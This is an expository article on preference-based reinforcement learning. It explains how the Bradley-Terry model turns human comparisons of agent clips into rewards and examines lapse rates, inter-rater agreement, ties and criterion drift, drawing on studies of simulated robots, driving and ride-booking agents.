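# Rater agreement, intransitive judgements and shifting criteria in comparisons of agent behaviour

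## How do comparisons of clips become a reward, and what is assumed about raters?

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a simulated robot or a program that plays video games, receives a number from its environment after each action. This number is the reward, and the agent learns to collect as much of it as possible. For a task like clearing a table, no one knows quite how to define the reward, but people can recognise when the task is done well. In preference-based reinforcement learning, researchers therefore show people two samples of the agent's behaviour, ask which is better, and fit a reward to the answers.

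The fit usually uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. It allows raters (the people who compare the clips) to be inconsistent in only one particular way. Researchers can check whether real raters are inconsistent in that way, for instance by having several people judge the same pair or by showing one person the same pair twice.

### The 2017 method

The method in its present form comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint paper from OpenAI and DeepMind. Wilson and colleagues had proposed asking much the same kind of question in 2012, and Akrour and colleagues had already learned from comparisons of whole trajectories in far smaller problems. The 2017 paper used deep neural networks to apply the idea to Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom.

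A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions that an agent produces in a task. A clip, which many papers call a segment, is a short stretch of a trajectory, usually shown as video. The 2017 system runs three processes at the same time. In the first, the agent acts and learns to increase its reward as estimated by the current reward model, a neural network that assigns a number to each step of behaviour. The second picks pairs of clips from the resulting trajectories and sends them to a rater. The third refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

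The raters were mostly contractors. They read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. Each clip lasted 1 to 2 seconds and an average answer took 3 to 5 seconds, so an experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. A simulated robot task used 700 comparisons and an Atari game used 5,500. Raters took a while to work out what was happening in very short clips, and for longer clips the answer time grew roughly in proportion to length, so Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips for which that proportion held.

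A rater could answer left, right, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the team discarded pairs marked "can't tell". Raters were asked to choose the clip "in which better things happen", judging only by events visible in it. On Atari, they were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, including how many lives it had left. For some tasks, the criteria were ranked. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, movement to the right came first, and raters considered the height of the body only if two clips were "roughly tied" on movement.

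Christiano and colleagues asked raters to compare clips rather than score them out of ten because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks.

### From choices to numbers

Write R_A for the sum of the reward model's outputs over clip A, and R_B for the same sum over clip B. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the chance that a rater prefers A:

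P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the reward gap, R_A − R_B. At a gap of 0, the rater is equally likely to pick either clip. At a gap of 1, the rater picks the higher-reward clip 73% of the time, rising to 88% at a gap of 2 and 95% at 3. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict results.

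Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the cross-entropy loss between these probabilities and the recorded answers. For a single answer, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that answer. If the model gives A an 80% chance, the loss is 0.22 when the rater picks A and 1.61 when the rater picks B. For a tie, the loss is the average of the two, which pulls the two clips' summed rewards toward each other.

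The formula uses only the gap between the two clips' rewards, so raters' choices don't show how much they like either clip on its own. Cattelan (2012) notes in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, a statistical review, that two people can make identical choices when one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. The choices also can't separate the size of the gap from the reliability of the raters. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) note in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that making raters noisier has the same effect on the formula as shrinking all the rewards. A gap of 2 therefore means only that raters would split 88 to 12 on that pair.

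The formula has hardly changed since. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes it as the common choice in preference-based reinforcement learning, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as the canonical reward model for language models. Human comparison of clips is now one of several sources of robot rewards. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) sort 114 reward models built on large pretrained networks into five families, and only one family consists of models whose output indicates only which behaviour is better. For some of those, a vision-language model makes the comparisons. *PAWS* (2026) still used people, with ten raters each comparing 50 pairs of clips on each of two simulated robot tasks, without the option of a tie.

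### What the formula takes for granted

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions: preferences are transitive, reward is a single number, preferences depend only on the difference in reward, and answers are independent and free of rater effects. It adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. It helps to divide them a little differently, because each can fail while the others hold.

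The method assumes that each clip has a single score, and these scores put all clips in one order. Under this assumption, a rater can produce a circular triad (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) only through noise. The Hopper instructions fit this assumption poorly, because they switch criterion when two clips are "roughly tied", and a rater who follows such a rule without mistakes can still produce a circular triad.

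For clips, the usual formula also assumes that the score is the sum of the rewards earned within the clip. Knox and colleagues give the example of two cars near a brick wall. One is speeding toward it but has not yet hit anything, and the other escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The summed score favours the first car because it has lost no reward so far, although most people would presumably prefer the second. The team then collected 1,812 choices from 50 people about three-step clips of a delivery vehicle on a grid. Coin-flip guesses give a cross-entropy loss of 0.693. Predicting the choices from summed reward lowered the loss to 0.620, and predicting them from how far each clip fell short of the best possible play lowered it to 0.573. Some of what looks like rater noise under the usual formula therefore comes from using the wrong score. The 2017 instructions, which told raters to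 look only at events inside the clip, probably encouraged people to judge by summed reward. Knox and colleagues are confident that training and the interface can influence how people choose.

The next assumption is that raters make most of their mistakes on close pairs, and that the error rate falls toward zero as the gap widens. The logistic curve is one of many that fit this assumption. Thurstone's 1927 model uses the normal curve instead, and Cattelan treats the two as members of one family.

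The formula also has no index for who is answering or when. If one rater cares about speed and another about posture, the fit gives them a single compromise score and treats their differences as noise. It does the same with criterion drift, when what a rater looks for changes during labelling. Christiano and colleagues found that on most Atari games, human answers trained the agent about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of synthetic answers computed from the game's score. They named inconsistency between contractors as one possible reason for the gap.

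The last assumption is that answers are independent, meaning that once the scores are fixed, one answer carries no information about the error in another. Cattelan observes that this holds when a different person judges each pair but may well fail when one person judges many, as in clip comparison, where each contractor answers hundreds or thousands of questions. A rater who has misunderstood which way the robot should run will get a whole batch wrong, and a thousand such answers contain much less information than the thousand independent answers assumed in the likelihood.

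### The 10% of random answers

Christiano and colleagues did not use the bare formula. They assumed that with a 10% chance the rater ignores the clips and answers uniformly at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, who built directly on the 2017 work, write the adjusted probability out:

P′ = 0.9 × P + 0.05

The stated reason for the random term was that human raters have a constant probability of error, however different the clips are. Someone may press the wrong arrow key, or look away for a second and a half and miss the clip. Without the random term, the logistic curve gives the worse clip only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being chosen at a gap of 10. A single slip then adds a loss of 10, which the reward model can reduce only by shrinking a gap that was correct. With the random term, the loss for the same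 slip is about 3 and can never go higher. Ibarz and colleagues say they keep the term to stop the reward model from overfitting to answers that may be mistakes.

Psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive, uses the term "lapse rate" for the share of answers given at random however easy the question. Half of these answers are right by luck, so the best attainable accuracy falls by half the lapse rate. *Psychophysical measurements in children* gives the example of a 5% lapse rate, which caps accuracy at 97.5%. The same article stresses that researchers cannot identify individual lapses from the data. One remedy is the catch trial, a question so easy that a wrong answer almost certainly means inattention. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts as lapses only errors that would persist however easy the question, since a mistake on the easiest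 item in a study may just mean that the item was not easy enough.

Knox and colleagues remark that the 2017 paper does not explain where its figure of 10% comes from. Ibarz and colleagues observed mistake rates between 5% and 10% in their own human-labelled Atari experiments, but a mistake rate is not the same as a lapse rate. A lapse rate of 10% produces only 5% wrong answers by itself, because half of random answers are right. Raters also make mistakes on close pairs, so these mistake rates imply a lapse rate of at most 10% to 20%.

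In the one direct test here, Knox and colleagues let the size of the random term vary, fitted it to their 1,812 choices, and found no improvement in the loss for any of the three scores they tried. But they had begun with 143 people and removed 58 who did poorly on a comprehension survey, then another 35 who had at least once preferred driving into a sheep, the worst event in the task, to not doing so. The second filter removes people for exactly the errors a lapse term is meant to describe, so the result is consistent with a low lapse rate among screened raters but has little bearing on unscreened ones.

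### How much agreement the model predicts

These assumptions together fix how often raters should agree. Take one pair of clips and let p be the chance that a rater picks the better one. Under Bradley-Terry every rater has the same p, and answers are independent. Two raters agree if both pick the better clip, which has probability p², or if both pick the worse one, which has probability (1 − p)². So

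expected agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

The probability that three raters are unanimous is p³ + (1 − p)³. The formulas cover only answers that name a winner. Bradley-Terry assigns no separate probability to ties, so a study that allows ties has to decide how to count them before its agreement rate can be compared with these numbers.

For a moderate gap of 2, the logistic curve gives 0.881, and the random term lowers this to 0.9 × 0.881 + 0.05 = 0.843. Two raters then agree with probability 0.843² + 0.157², or 73.5%, compared with 79.0% without the random term. So even if both raters behave as the model assumes and each is right about five times in six on a pair, more than a quarter of the double-checked answers will conflict.

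| Reward gap | Better clip chosen, plain formula | Better clip chosen, 10% random answers | Two raters agree | Three raters unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.8% | 58.6% | 38.0% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 84.3% | 73.5% | 60.2% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 90.7% | 83.2% | 74.8% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.4% | 89.4% | 84.1% |
| No limit | 100% | 95.0% | 90.5% | 85.75% |

*The last two columns include the 10% of random answers.*

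The bottom row shows the upper limits. With the random term, p cannot exceed 0.95, however obvious the choice, so expected agreement cannot exceed 90.5% for two raters or 85.75% for three. The two-rater limit is 90.5% because both raters are paying attention 81% of the time and always agree when the gap is huge; in the other 19%, at least one is guessing, and they agree half the time. A small study can exceed this limit by chance, since with 100 pairs the standard error near 90.5% is about 3 percentage points. A large study that exceeded it would show that the lapse rate was below 10%, if the model's other assumptions held. Agreement of 95%, for example, would imply a lapse rate of roughly 5% or less.

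Agreement below the ceiling is much harder to interpret because close pairs also lower it. The agreement rate therefore depends heavily on which pairs the raters saw. Christiano and colleagues trained several copies of the reward model and favoured pairs on which the copies disagreed most, while Ibarz and colleagues drew clips at random, so there is no reason to expect the same agreement rate from both procedures. Mixing easy and hard pairs also means that the formula no longer gives the expected agreement from average accuracy. If half the pairs have p = 0.95 and half have p = 0.55, the average rater is right 75% of the time. Putting 0.75 into the formula gives 62.5%, but the true expected agreement is 70.5%. Working backward from 70.5% as though all pairs were alike gives an accuracy of 82% instead of 75%.

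The model also predicts that a rater will repeat a choice exactly as often as two raters agree, with the same ceiling on both rates. This is because it does not distinguish between raters, so showing a pair to one person twice is the same as showing it to two people. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove a general version of this result in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* If the two answers are coded as +1 and −1, and τ is the variance, across raters, of each rater's own average answer to a given pair, then the disagreement rate between two raters exceeds the rate within one rater by exactly τ/2, and Bradley-Terry requires τ to be zero.

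If 75% of all answers on a pair favour clip A, every rater might choose A with probability 0.75, or three quarters of the raters might always choose A and the rest always choose B. In both cases, two randomly chosen raters agree 62.5% of the time. If the same raters judge the pair again, they repeat their answers 62.5% of the time in the first case and every time in the second. Saravanan and colleagues show that it is impossible to tell such cases apart using only anonymous one-off answers, however many are collected.

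## How often do two raters agree?

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two raters give the same answer. Two people who never looked at the screen would also match fairly often, so many studies add Cohen's kappa, which takes out the agreement that luck alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each answer. If both raters choose left half the time and right half the time, they agree by chance on 50% of pairs (0.5² + 0.5²), so an observed agreement of 80% gives a kappa of 0.6.

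Chance agreement is much higher when raters give one answer far more often than the other. Suppose two people judge whether an agent's run passed or failed, and each passes 90% of runs. They would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). An observed agreement of 80% is then slightly worse than chance, with a kappa of −0.11, and even 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44. Clip comparisons mostly avoid this problem as long as the researchers shuffle which clip appears on the left.

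They don't escape the problem of ties. Here is an invented set of answers from two raters who each judged the same 100 pairs:

| | Second rater: left | Second rater: tie | Second rater: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: left | 34 | 4 | 2 |
| First rater: tie | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| First rater: right | 2 | 4 | 34 |

The raters give the same answer on 80 of the 100 pairs. In 4 of the 20 conflicts, one rater prefers the left clip and the other prefers the right. In the other 16, one rater picks a winner and the other calls a tie. A researcher could count those 16 as full disagreements, which gives 80% agreement, or as half agreements, which gives 88%. Excluding every pair that either rater called a tie leaves 68 matches in 72 pairs, or 94%. Kappa rises from 0.69 with all answers kept to 0.89 without the ties. Since all these figures come from the same answers, an agreement rate means little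 without knowing how ties were handled.

### Five questions about a simulated walker

In *AlignDiff*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) wanted to let a user adjust how a simulated robot moves, for instance by making it faster or more like a person. They hired 100 crowd workers to watch pairs of three-second clips and answer "left", "equal" or "right" to say which clip showed more of each attribute. The attributes for Walker, a simplified two-legged robot, were speed, stride length, torso height, preference for the left leg over the right, and "humanness", meaning how closely the robot moves like a human.

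No two workers labelled the same pairs, so the main dataset can't be used to measure agreement. Dong and colleagues therefore asked the workers to take part again, and the three who agreed all judged the same 100 randomly chosen pairs. The team counted agreement only when all three gave the same answer, which is a stricter standard than agreement between two people.

| Attribute | All three agree, ties kept | All three agree, ties excluded | Equivalent agreement between two raters, ties excluded | Splits in which nobody chose "equal" |
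|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 84% | 99% | 99.3% | at most 1 of 16 |
| Stride length | 81% | 93% | 95.3% | at most 6 of 19 |
| Leg preference | 79% | 97% | 98.0% | at most 2 of 21 |
| Torso height | 77% | 91% | 94.0% | at most 8 of 23 |
| Humanness | 72% | 86% | 90.7% | at most 12 of 28 |

*The second and third columns are the published figures. The last two follow from them by arithmetic.*

The fourth column translates unanimity into the more familiar two-person rate. When left and right are the only answers, three raters either all agree or split two to one. There are three ways to pick two people out of three. If the answer is unanimous, all three of those twosomes agree, and if it is split, only one does. So

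agreement between two raters = unanimity + (1 − unanimity) / 3

and 86% unanimity on humanness is the same thing as 90.7% agreement between two raters. This conversion needs no assumption about how hard the pairs were. It does need there to be only two answers, since with ties kept, three people can give three different answers. The 72% for humanness with ties kept therefore corresponds to somewhere between 72% and 81% agreement between two raters.

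The last column suggests that most of the disagreements involved a tie. Dong and colleagues do not report how many pairs remained after they excluded ties, but the rounded percentages limit the possibilities. On speed, the three raters split on 16 pairs, and agreement among the tie-free pairs was 99%. One remaining split gives 99% only if at least 67 pairs remained, and two would need at least 134, which is more than the study had. So if the exclusion removed every pair that any rater called equal, at least one rater chose "equal" in 15 of the 16 splits on speed. Applying the same reasoning to the other attributes, at least 78 of the 107 splits in total involved a tie.

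Raters disagreed mostly about whether a difference was big enough to report, and much less about which clip had more of the attribute. That is fairly good news for a reward model, since one rater can honestly call a small gap a tie while another honestly calls it a win. Disagreements about which clip had more of the attribute were most common for humanness, but even there they made up fewer than half of all disagreements.

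### Do these figures rule out 10% random answers?

If 10% of answers were random, three raters would be unanimous on at most 85.75% of pairs. With ties excluded, the rate of unanimity for humanness is almost exactly at that ceiling, and the rates for the other four attributes are above it. The rate for speed is far above it. If the true rate for speed were 85.75%, the chance of at most one split in its 67 pairs would be roughly 1 in 2,500.

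This evidence against a 10% lapse rate is weaker than it looks, because ties were excluded. Suppose a distracted rater presses one of the three buttons at random. On pairs with an obvious winner, a third of those presses will be "equal", and excluding ties removes those pairs along with the evidence of the lapse. The ceiling on unanimity among the remaining pairs then rises to 90%. Torso height and stride length are within sampling error of that ceiling, and only speed and leg preference are clearly above it. A rater who missed a clip may also be more likely to press "equal" than to guess. If inattentive raters always did so, every lapse would disappear from the data and the ceiling would be 100%.

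The figures with ties kept avoid this problem. If lapses fall evenly on the three buttons, a 10% lapse rate caps unanimity at 81.3%. Unanimity was 84% for speed and 81% for stride length, with a standard error of about 4 points on 100 pairs, so neither figure rules out a 10% lapse rate. But unanimity would reach the cap only if all 100 pairs were obvious or obviously equal, which is unlikely for randomly chosen pairs of three-second clips. The raw figure for speed therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, a lapse rate below 10%.

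Dong and colleagues also checked the crowdsourced answers against Walker's actual speed and torso height, which the physics simulator records. This comparison bears more directly on lapses. The answers matched 85.55% of the time on speed and 84.25% on height, rising to 96.96% and 98.16% with ties excluded. Two clips almost never have exactly the same measured speed, so presumably nearly every "equal" answer counted as a mismatch in the first two figures. If so, workers chose "equal" on about 12% of speed questions and 14% of height questions, and when they picked a winner they were wrong about 3% of the time on speed and 2% on height.

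A 10% lapse rate alone would make 5% of the named winners wrong if distracted workers never pressed "equal", and 3.4% if they pressed it a third of the time. The observed error rates are below both, only slightly for speed but clearly for height, even though they include any honest mistakes on close pairs. So 10% looks too high for these workers on these two questions, unless the inattentive ones mostly pressed "equal". This is better evidence than the three-person study because it covers the main body of workers rather than three who volunteered to return.

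This evidence still concerns questions with a physical answer. A simulator can't measure how humanlike a clip is, so there is nothing to check the raters against on humanness, the attribute with the lowest agreement. Some disagreements about humanness may be mistakes, and others may arise because raters mean different things by the word. Dong and colleagues suggest the second explanation, that judging criteria vary between individuals, but they did not collect the test-retest data needed to test it.

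### Matching the experts on a left turn

*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), by an overlapping team, reports a higher figure for driving. The team built a platform for collecting human feedback and used about 100 crowd workers, none of whom had experience in reinforcement learning or robotics. To test the procedure, the team had experts label 300 simulated driving trajectories in which a car turns left across a junction. Five crowdsourcing groups or individuals (the paper calls them "instances") then each labelled 100 trajectories under three conditions.

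In the first condition, workers saw only a description of the task. The second added five worked examples, in which an expert labelled a case and explained the reasoning. The third added filtering, in which the team mixed a small set of expert-labelled questions into the work and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. They also looked at the labels as they came in and rewrote the task description where workers seemed confused. Yuan and colleagues found that each addition significantly improved accuracy, and the full procedure reached 98% agreement with the experts.

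That 98% measures how often labels match the experts' answers, not how often raters agree with each other. If two raters each match the experts 98% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they agree with each other about 96% of the time, and more often if they tend to make the same mistakes. The figure is also partly circular as a measurement of people, because the filter removes labels for departing from the experts and the score then counts how rarely the remaining labels do so. The 98% describes the finished dataset well, but it overstates by an unknown amount how reliably an ordinary person judges driving, so it can't be compared with the 10% random term.

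The task was also very well defined, which left workers little to disagree about except small differences in speed. They applied a ranked list of rules. A car that reached the finish beat one that did not. If that didn't decide it, a car that stayed on the road without a collision beat one that failed to. If the cars were still tied, the faster one won, and workers could answer "equal" only if average speeds differed by less than 0.2 metres per second.

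The rules for the same team's straight-road tasks are looser. A car wins if it is more than 3 metres per second faster. Otherwise, workers compare how well the cars stay in the target lane, and they may again answer "equal" if there is no real difference in lane-keeping and the speeds are within 0.2 metres per second. If both cars keep to the lane and one is 1 metre per second faster, the rules give neither a winner nor a tie. Workers have to use their own judgement on those pairs, so there is no reason to expect 98% agreement.

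Researchers can filter pairs as well as labels or workers, but filtering pairs affects reported agreement differently. For example, 100 pairs of driving clips might include 70 with a clear winner and 30 that are ambiguous, perhaps because one car is faster and the other is smoother. Two raters who agree on 95% of the clear pairs and 55% of the ambiguous ones agree on 83% overall. If the researchers drop the ambiguous pairs before they compute agreement, they report 95%. Agreement rises because the remaining pairs are easier to judge, while the raters' skill is unchanged.

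Dropping such pairs can make sense when evaluating an automated judge, because the evaluation needs answers that people accept as correct, and a coin-flip pair only adds noise to the judge's score. But a reward model has to score every behaviour the agent produces, including the ambiguous ones, and an agreement rate from the clean set doesn't show how noisy the labels would be for those. Removing careless raters is easier to justify as noise reduction, at least if the test questions have answers that any attentive person would give. If the answers depend on taste, the filter also removes attentive people whose tastes differ.

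### Transcripts of agents that book rides

Agents built on language models are harder to judge from a short clip, because their behaviour consists of messages and calls to software tools. In *RideWay*, Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) from the ride-hailing company Didi studied agents that book rides for a simulated customer. The agent talks to the customer in Chinese and uses tools for tasks such as looking up addresses, estimating journey times and creating orders. They wanted to know which of two successful runs people consider more efficient.

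Raters read the full transcripts of two runs at the same task, along with the task scenario and the grading rubric. They did not see which model produced each run or a count of its steps. The instructions defined efficiency as the absence of detours, either redundant tool calls or avoidable back-and-forth with the customer. Raters were told to ignore tone, politeness and style, and were encouraged to answer "tie" when the runs were about equally efficient.

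Most pairs had one rater. To check agreement, a second person relabelled 23 pairs in which the two runs had the same number of excess messages to the customer and differed only in their tool calls. The two raters agreed on 18 of the 23 pairs (78.3%), with a kappa of 0.658. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 36%, so the raters must have used "tie" quite often. If they had never used "tie" and had chosen each run equally often, 78.3% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.57.

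The two raters agreed on all of another 17 pairs, in which the runs differed in the number of messages. Both samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval around 18 out of 23 runs from about 58% to 90%, and 17 out of 17 is compatible with a true agreement rate in the low 80s. If the five disagreements had been distributed at random among the 40 pairs, all five would have been among the 23 tool-call pairs about one time in twenty. The contrast is therefore suggestive, and it also has a sensible explanation.

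An extra message nearly always makes work for the customer, who has to read it and reply. An extra tool call may be a waste, as when one agent made five wrong guesses at a location before using the destination it had been given. It may also be a useful check, such as looking up the travel time to several pickup points before booking. The run with fewer calls won in 11 of the 22 held-out tool-call pairs where the main rater named a winner.

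The tool-call judgements are not mostly noise. Han and colleagues also compared each rater with their own efficiency formula, which on these pairs amounts to preferring the run with fewer excess calls. The formula agreed with one rater on 52.2% of pairs and with the other on 60.9%, while the two raters agreed with each other on 78.3%. Both raters were evidently responding to something in the transcripts that a count of calls leaves out. A reward model given only the counts would treat that shared judgement as random error.

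The selection of pairs also lowered agreement. Both runs in every pair had succeeded at the task, so raters never saw the comparison that people would find easiest, between a run that booked the ride and one that didn't. The walker study instead removed hard pairs by excluding ties, so its 99% agreement on walking speed is not directly comparable with the 78.3% here.

### Pass or fail

A rater can also judge whether a single run succeeded, instead of comparing two runs. We might expect people to agree more about this, since the task usually comes with conditions that a run either meets or doesn't. The RideWay study's result is consistent with that expectation, but it compares a person with a panel of three language models. The person judged 75 randomly chosen runs without seeing the panel's verdicts and agreed with the panel on 90.7% of them (kappa = 0.813).

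Chance agreement here was close to 50%, so lopsided answers did not inflate the raw figure. The person and the panel had the same rubric, the same description of what the customer wanted and the same record of the final booking, which must have helped. But language models may make mistakes that people would not, so 90.7% could be higher or lower than the rate at which two people would agree. It is also weak evidence for a general claim that pass/fail verdicts are more reliable than comparisons.

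All seven disagreements between the person and the panel were on runs from the weaker half of the 24 models. They agreed on all 30 runs from the stronger half. When the three models on the panel were unanimous, the person agreed with them 93.4% of the time. When the panel split two to one, agreement fell to 78.6%, though that group had only 14 runs. So some runs are borderline, just as some pairs of clips are close, and a pass/fail question can be hard for much the same reason as a comparison.

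The perfect score on the stronger models is also less impressive than it sounds, because the six most successful models passed 82.9% of their trials. Two judges who each passed 83% of runs at random would agree on about 72% of them.

Pass/fail verdicts leave out a lot of information. In the RideWay data, both members of every pair that raters compared for efficiency would have passed. Raters can largely agree on what counts as a success and still disagree about which success was better, and a reward model learns that second judgement from comparisons.

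### Data that were not built to measure agreement

Several of the larger collections of comparisons were designed to rank agents or to train a reward model, and a design can do either well without ever showing the same pair to two people. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) contains 3,049 comparisons of agents playing the building game Minecraft on four tasks, such as making a waterfall and taking a picture of it. The 65 raters had to pass a quiz about the game, and they could answer "draw". For each question, the system picked a task at random and then chose two videos to reduce the uncertainty in the ranking of agents as much as possible.

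This procedure is efficient for ranking agents, because a second opinion on the same two videos usually adds less information than a first opinion on two new ones. But it has no fixed set of pairs that several people judge, so it doesn't naturally produce a measure of agreement between raters. Milani and colleagues did exclude raters whose answers fell short of their standards, such as people who gave the same answer on every task. They also asked raters to give a written reason for every choice. The reasons show what a rater was looking at, which most clip data do not, but they can't show whether someone else would have made the same choice.

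Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) recruited five raters for *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* to judge which of two simulated robot hands moved in a more human-like way. The raters watched whole attempts at a task, because the team thought clips of such short tasks would be harder to judge. They gave 1,000 answers in each round of training, each a choice of left, right or "not sure" that took 10 to 20 seconds. It would be useful to know how often the five raters agreed, since the walker raters agreed least on human-likeness.

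Ding and colleagues can use their preference score to show that training improved the robot's movements on average, but not to show how often two raters agree. The score is the number of times raters preferred one set of behaviours minus the number of times they preferred the other, divided by the number of comparisons. A score of 0.2 could mean that every rater prefers the new behaviour on the same 60% of pairs and the old behaviour on the other 40%, in which case any two raters always agree. It could also mean that three raters always prefer the new behaviour and two always prefer the old, in which case two raters picked at random agree 40% of the time.

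Most of the data on agent behaviour also lacks a direct measure of agreement between raters. The main walker dataset had one worker per pair, and the efficiency comparisons of ride-booking agents mostly had one rater per pair. The driving figure measures agreement with experts. These studies directly measured agreement between people only twice, with three raters on 100 pairs of walker clips and two raters on 40 pairs of transcripts.

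### Which tasks produce disagreement?

The walker study gives the fairest comparison between kinds of question, because the same three people judged the same 100 pairs on all five attributes. Humanness had the lowest agreement whether or not ties were included, which Dong and colleagues attribute to its abstractness. Their instructions did say that a robot which falls, shakes or stands unsteadily is less human-like, so the raters had a rule for the worst cases but not for the rest.

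Abstractness can't fully explain the differences in agreement, because torso height is not abstract and had the second-lowest agreement. Raters may find it hard to see a small difference in average height over a few seconds of movement. With ties excluded, agreement was 91% for height and 86% for humanness, a gap too small to mean much on fewer than 90 pairs. Agreement on speed and leg preference was clearly higher than on humanness.

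A small test by Yuan and colleagues suggests that people agree more about what humanness means than the 72% implies. They trained a walker to move with low, medium and high humanness and asked five people to pick the most and least human-like of three clips. All five picked the intended clip as most human-like, and four picked the intended clip as least human-like. The word seems clear enough when clips differ that much, but the three raters in the agreement study compared randomly chosen pairs, many of which presumably differed less.

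Dong and colleagues also cite a model's accuracy at predicting the crowd's answers as support for the abstractness explanation. On humanness, the model predicted 87.6% of held-out answers when trained on 3,200 labels but only 79.3% when trained on 800, while its accuracy on the other attributes barely changed. This suggests that humanness is harder to learn from few examples, but the model's accuracy is a poor guide to rater agreement. With the full training set, the model was less accurate on stride length and leg preference, at about 82% to 83%, even though the raters agreed more on both than on humanness.

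The tool-call pairs add a different source of disagreement. Raters have to decide whether a step served a purpose, which depends on what the agent knew at the time and what the customer would have wanted. Two careful readers can disagree about this, even though the RideWay definition of efficiency is not especially abstract and nothing in a transcript is hard to see. The same difficulty probably arises with other agents whose work involves a lot of checking, such as those that write software, though the RideWay data do not test this.

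Detailed instructions probably raise agreement more than anything else, partly because they change the question raters are answering. For another simulated walking robot, Yuan and colleagues told workers that a robot about to fall loses to one that walks normally, even if the falling robot has travelled further. Workers who might otherwise have favoured distance will then mostly agree with everyone else, and the fitted reward will contain the researchers' view of falling. If a team knows what it wants from the robot, this is the purpose of the instructions. But a high agreement rate on a task with detailed rules is mainly evidence that raters can follow the rules, and much weaker evidence of whether they would have preferred the same behaviour without them.

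## Do raters err more when clips are close?

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that raters make most of their mistakes on close pairs. Researchers can test this with simulated robots, because the simulator computes a reward for every clip. They ask people which clip is better and count how often people pick the one with the higher reward. This happens less often as the gap in reward shrinks, but it is much less clear how many of the other choices are mistakes.

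### What the curve should look like

If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, the share who choose the higher-reward clip starts at 50% when the reward gap is near zero, rises steeply as the gap grows, and then flattens out toward 100%. If raters sometimes answer at random, the share levels off lower, at 95% for a lapse rate of 10%.

How error rates change with the closeness of the clips depends on the kind of rater. Many experiments replace people with a scripted rater, a program that picks the clip with the higher summed reward, sometimes with noise added. One common script flips a fixed share of the answers. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, point out that such flips affect easy and hard comparisons alike, whereas Bradley-Terry noise mainly affects close ones. Another script answers at random when the difference in summed reward is below some threshold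 and always correctly when it is above. A human rater might also favour one side of the screen.

| Rater | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 | Very large gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 73% | 95% | 100% |
| Bradley-Terry with 10% random answers | 71% | 91% | 95% |
| Perfect, but with 10% of answers flipped | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Random below a gap of 2, perfect above | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Bradley-Terry with a pull to the left worth 1 unit | 69% | 93% | 100% |

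*Share of answers that favour the higher-reward clip, by arithmetic. The last row assumes that the better clip appears equally often on each side.*

The side bias barely shows in this table because shuffling the clips averages it out, but plotting the two sides separately reveals it. At a gap of 1, the biased rater chooses the better clip 88% of the time when it is on the left and 50% of the time when it is on the right.

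A rater who judges by a different standard is harder to spot. Suppose someone always picks the clip with the higher total of simulator reward and smoothness of movement. Differences in smoothness will often decide the answer when the reward gap is small, but rarely when it is large, so the curve rises from 50% toward 100%, just as it would for a noisy rater. If those differences follow a logistic distribution with the right spread, independently of the reward gap, the curve matches Bradley-Terry exactly, even though this person would answer every pair the same way every time. A curve of this shape is therefore weak evidence that raters are noisy.

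### Sixty pairs at each gap

*S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024), a paper about choosing pairs that people can tell apart, tests the curve most directly. Labellers watched pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated robots and picked the clip that better achieved a stated goal, such as running as fast as possible. They judged 60 pairs at each of several gaps in the simulator's reward. Their answers matched the reward less often as the gap narrowed, as Bradley-Terry predicts.

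Sixty answers per gap are enough to show a clear downward trend but too few to establish the shape of the curve. The standard error is about 4 percentage points where the match rate is 90% and more than 6 points where it is 50%. Thurstone's normal curve never differs from a suitably scaled logistic curve by more than about 1 point, so this test couldn't distinguish them. It would also provide little information about lapses, because a 10% lapse rate would still give an average of 57 matches out of 60 on the easiest pairs, and a perfect 60 about one time in twenty.

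Mu and colleagues also did the labelling themselves. They knew the tasks and presumably what the test was meant to show, and their instructions closely followed the simulator's reward. For the running task, they chose the faster robot or, if the speeds were similar, the one that had travelled further, which is nearly the same criterion when clips are of equal length. They had little reason to apply standards of their own, so the test mostly measures how small a difference an informed, attentive person can see in 1.5 seconds, and crowd workers would probably do worse.

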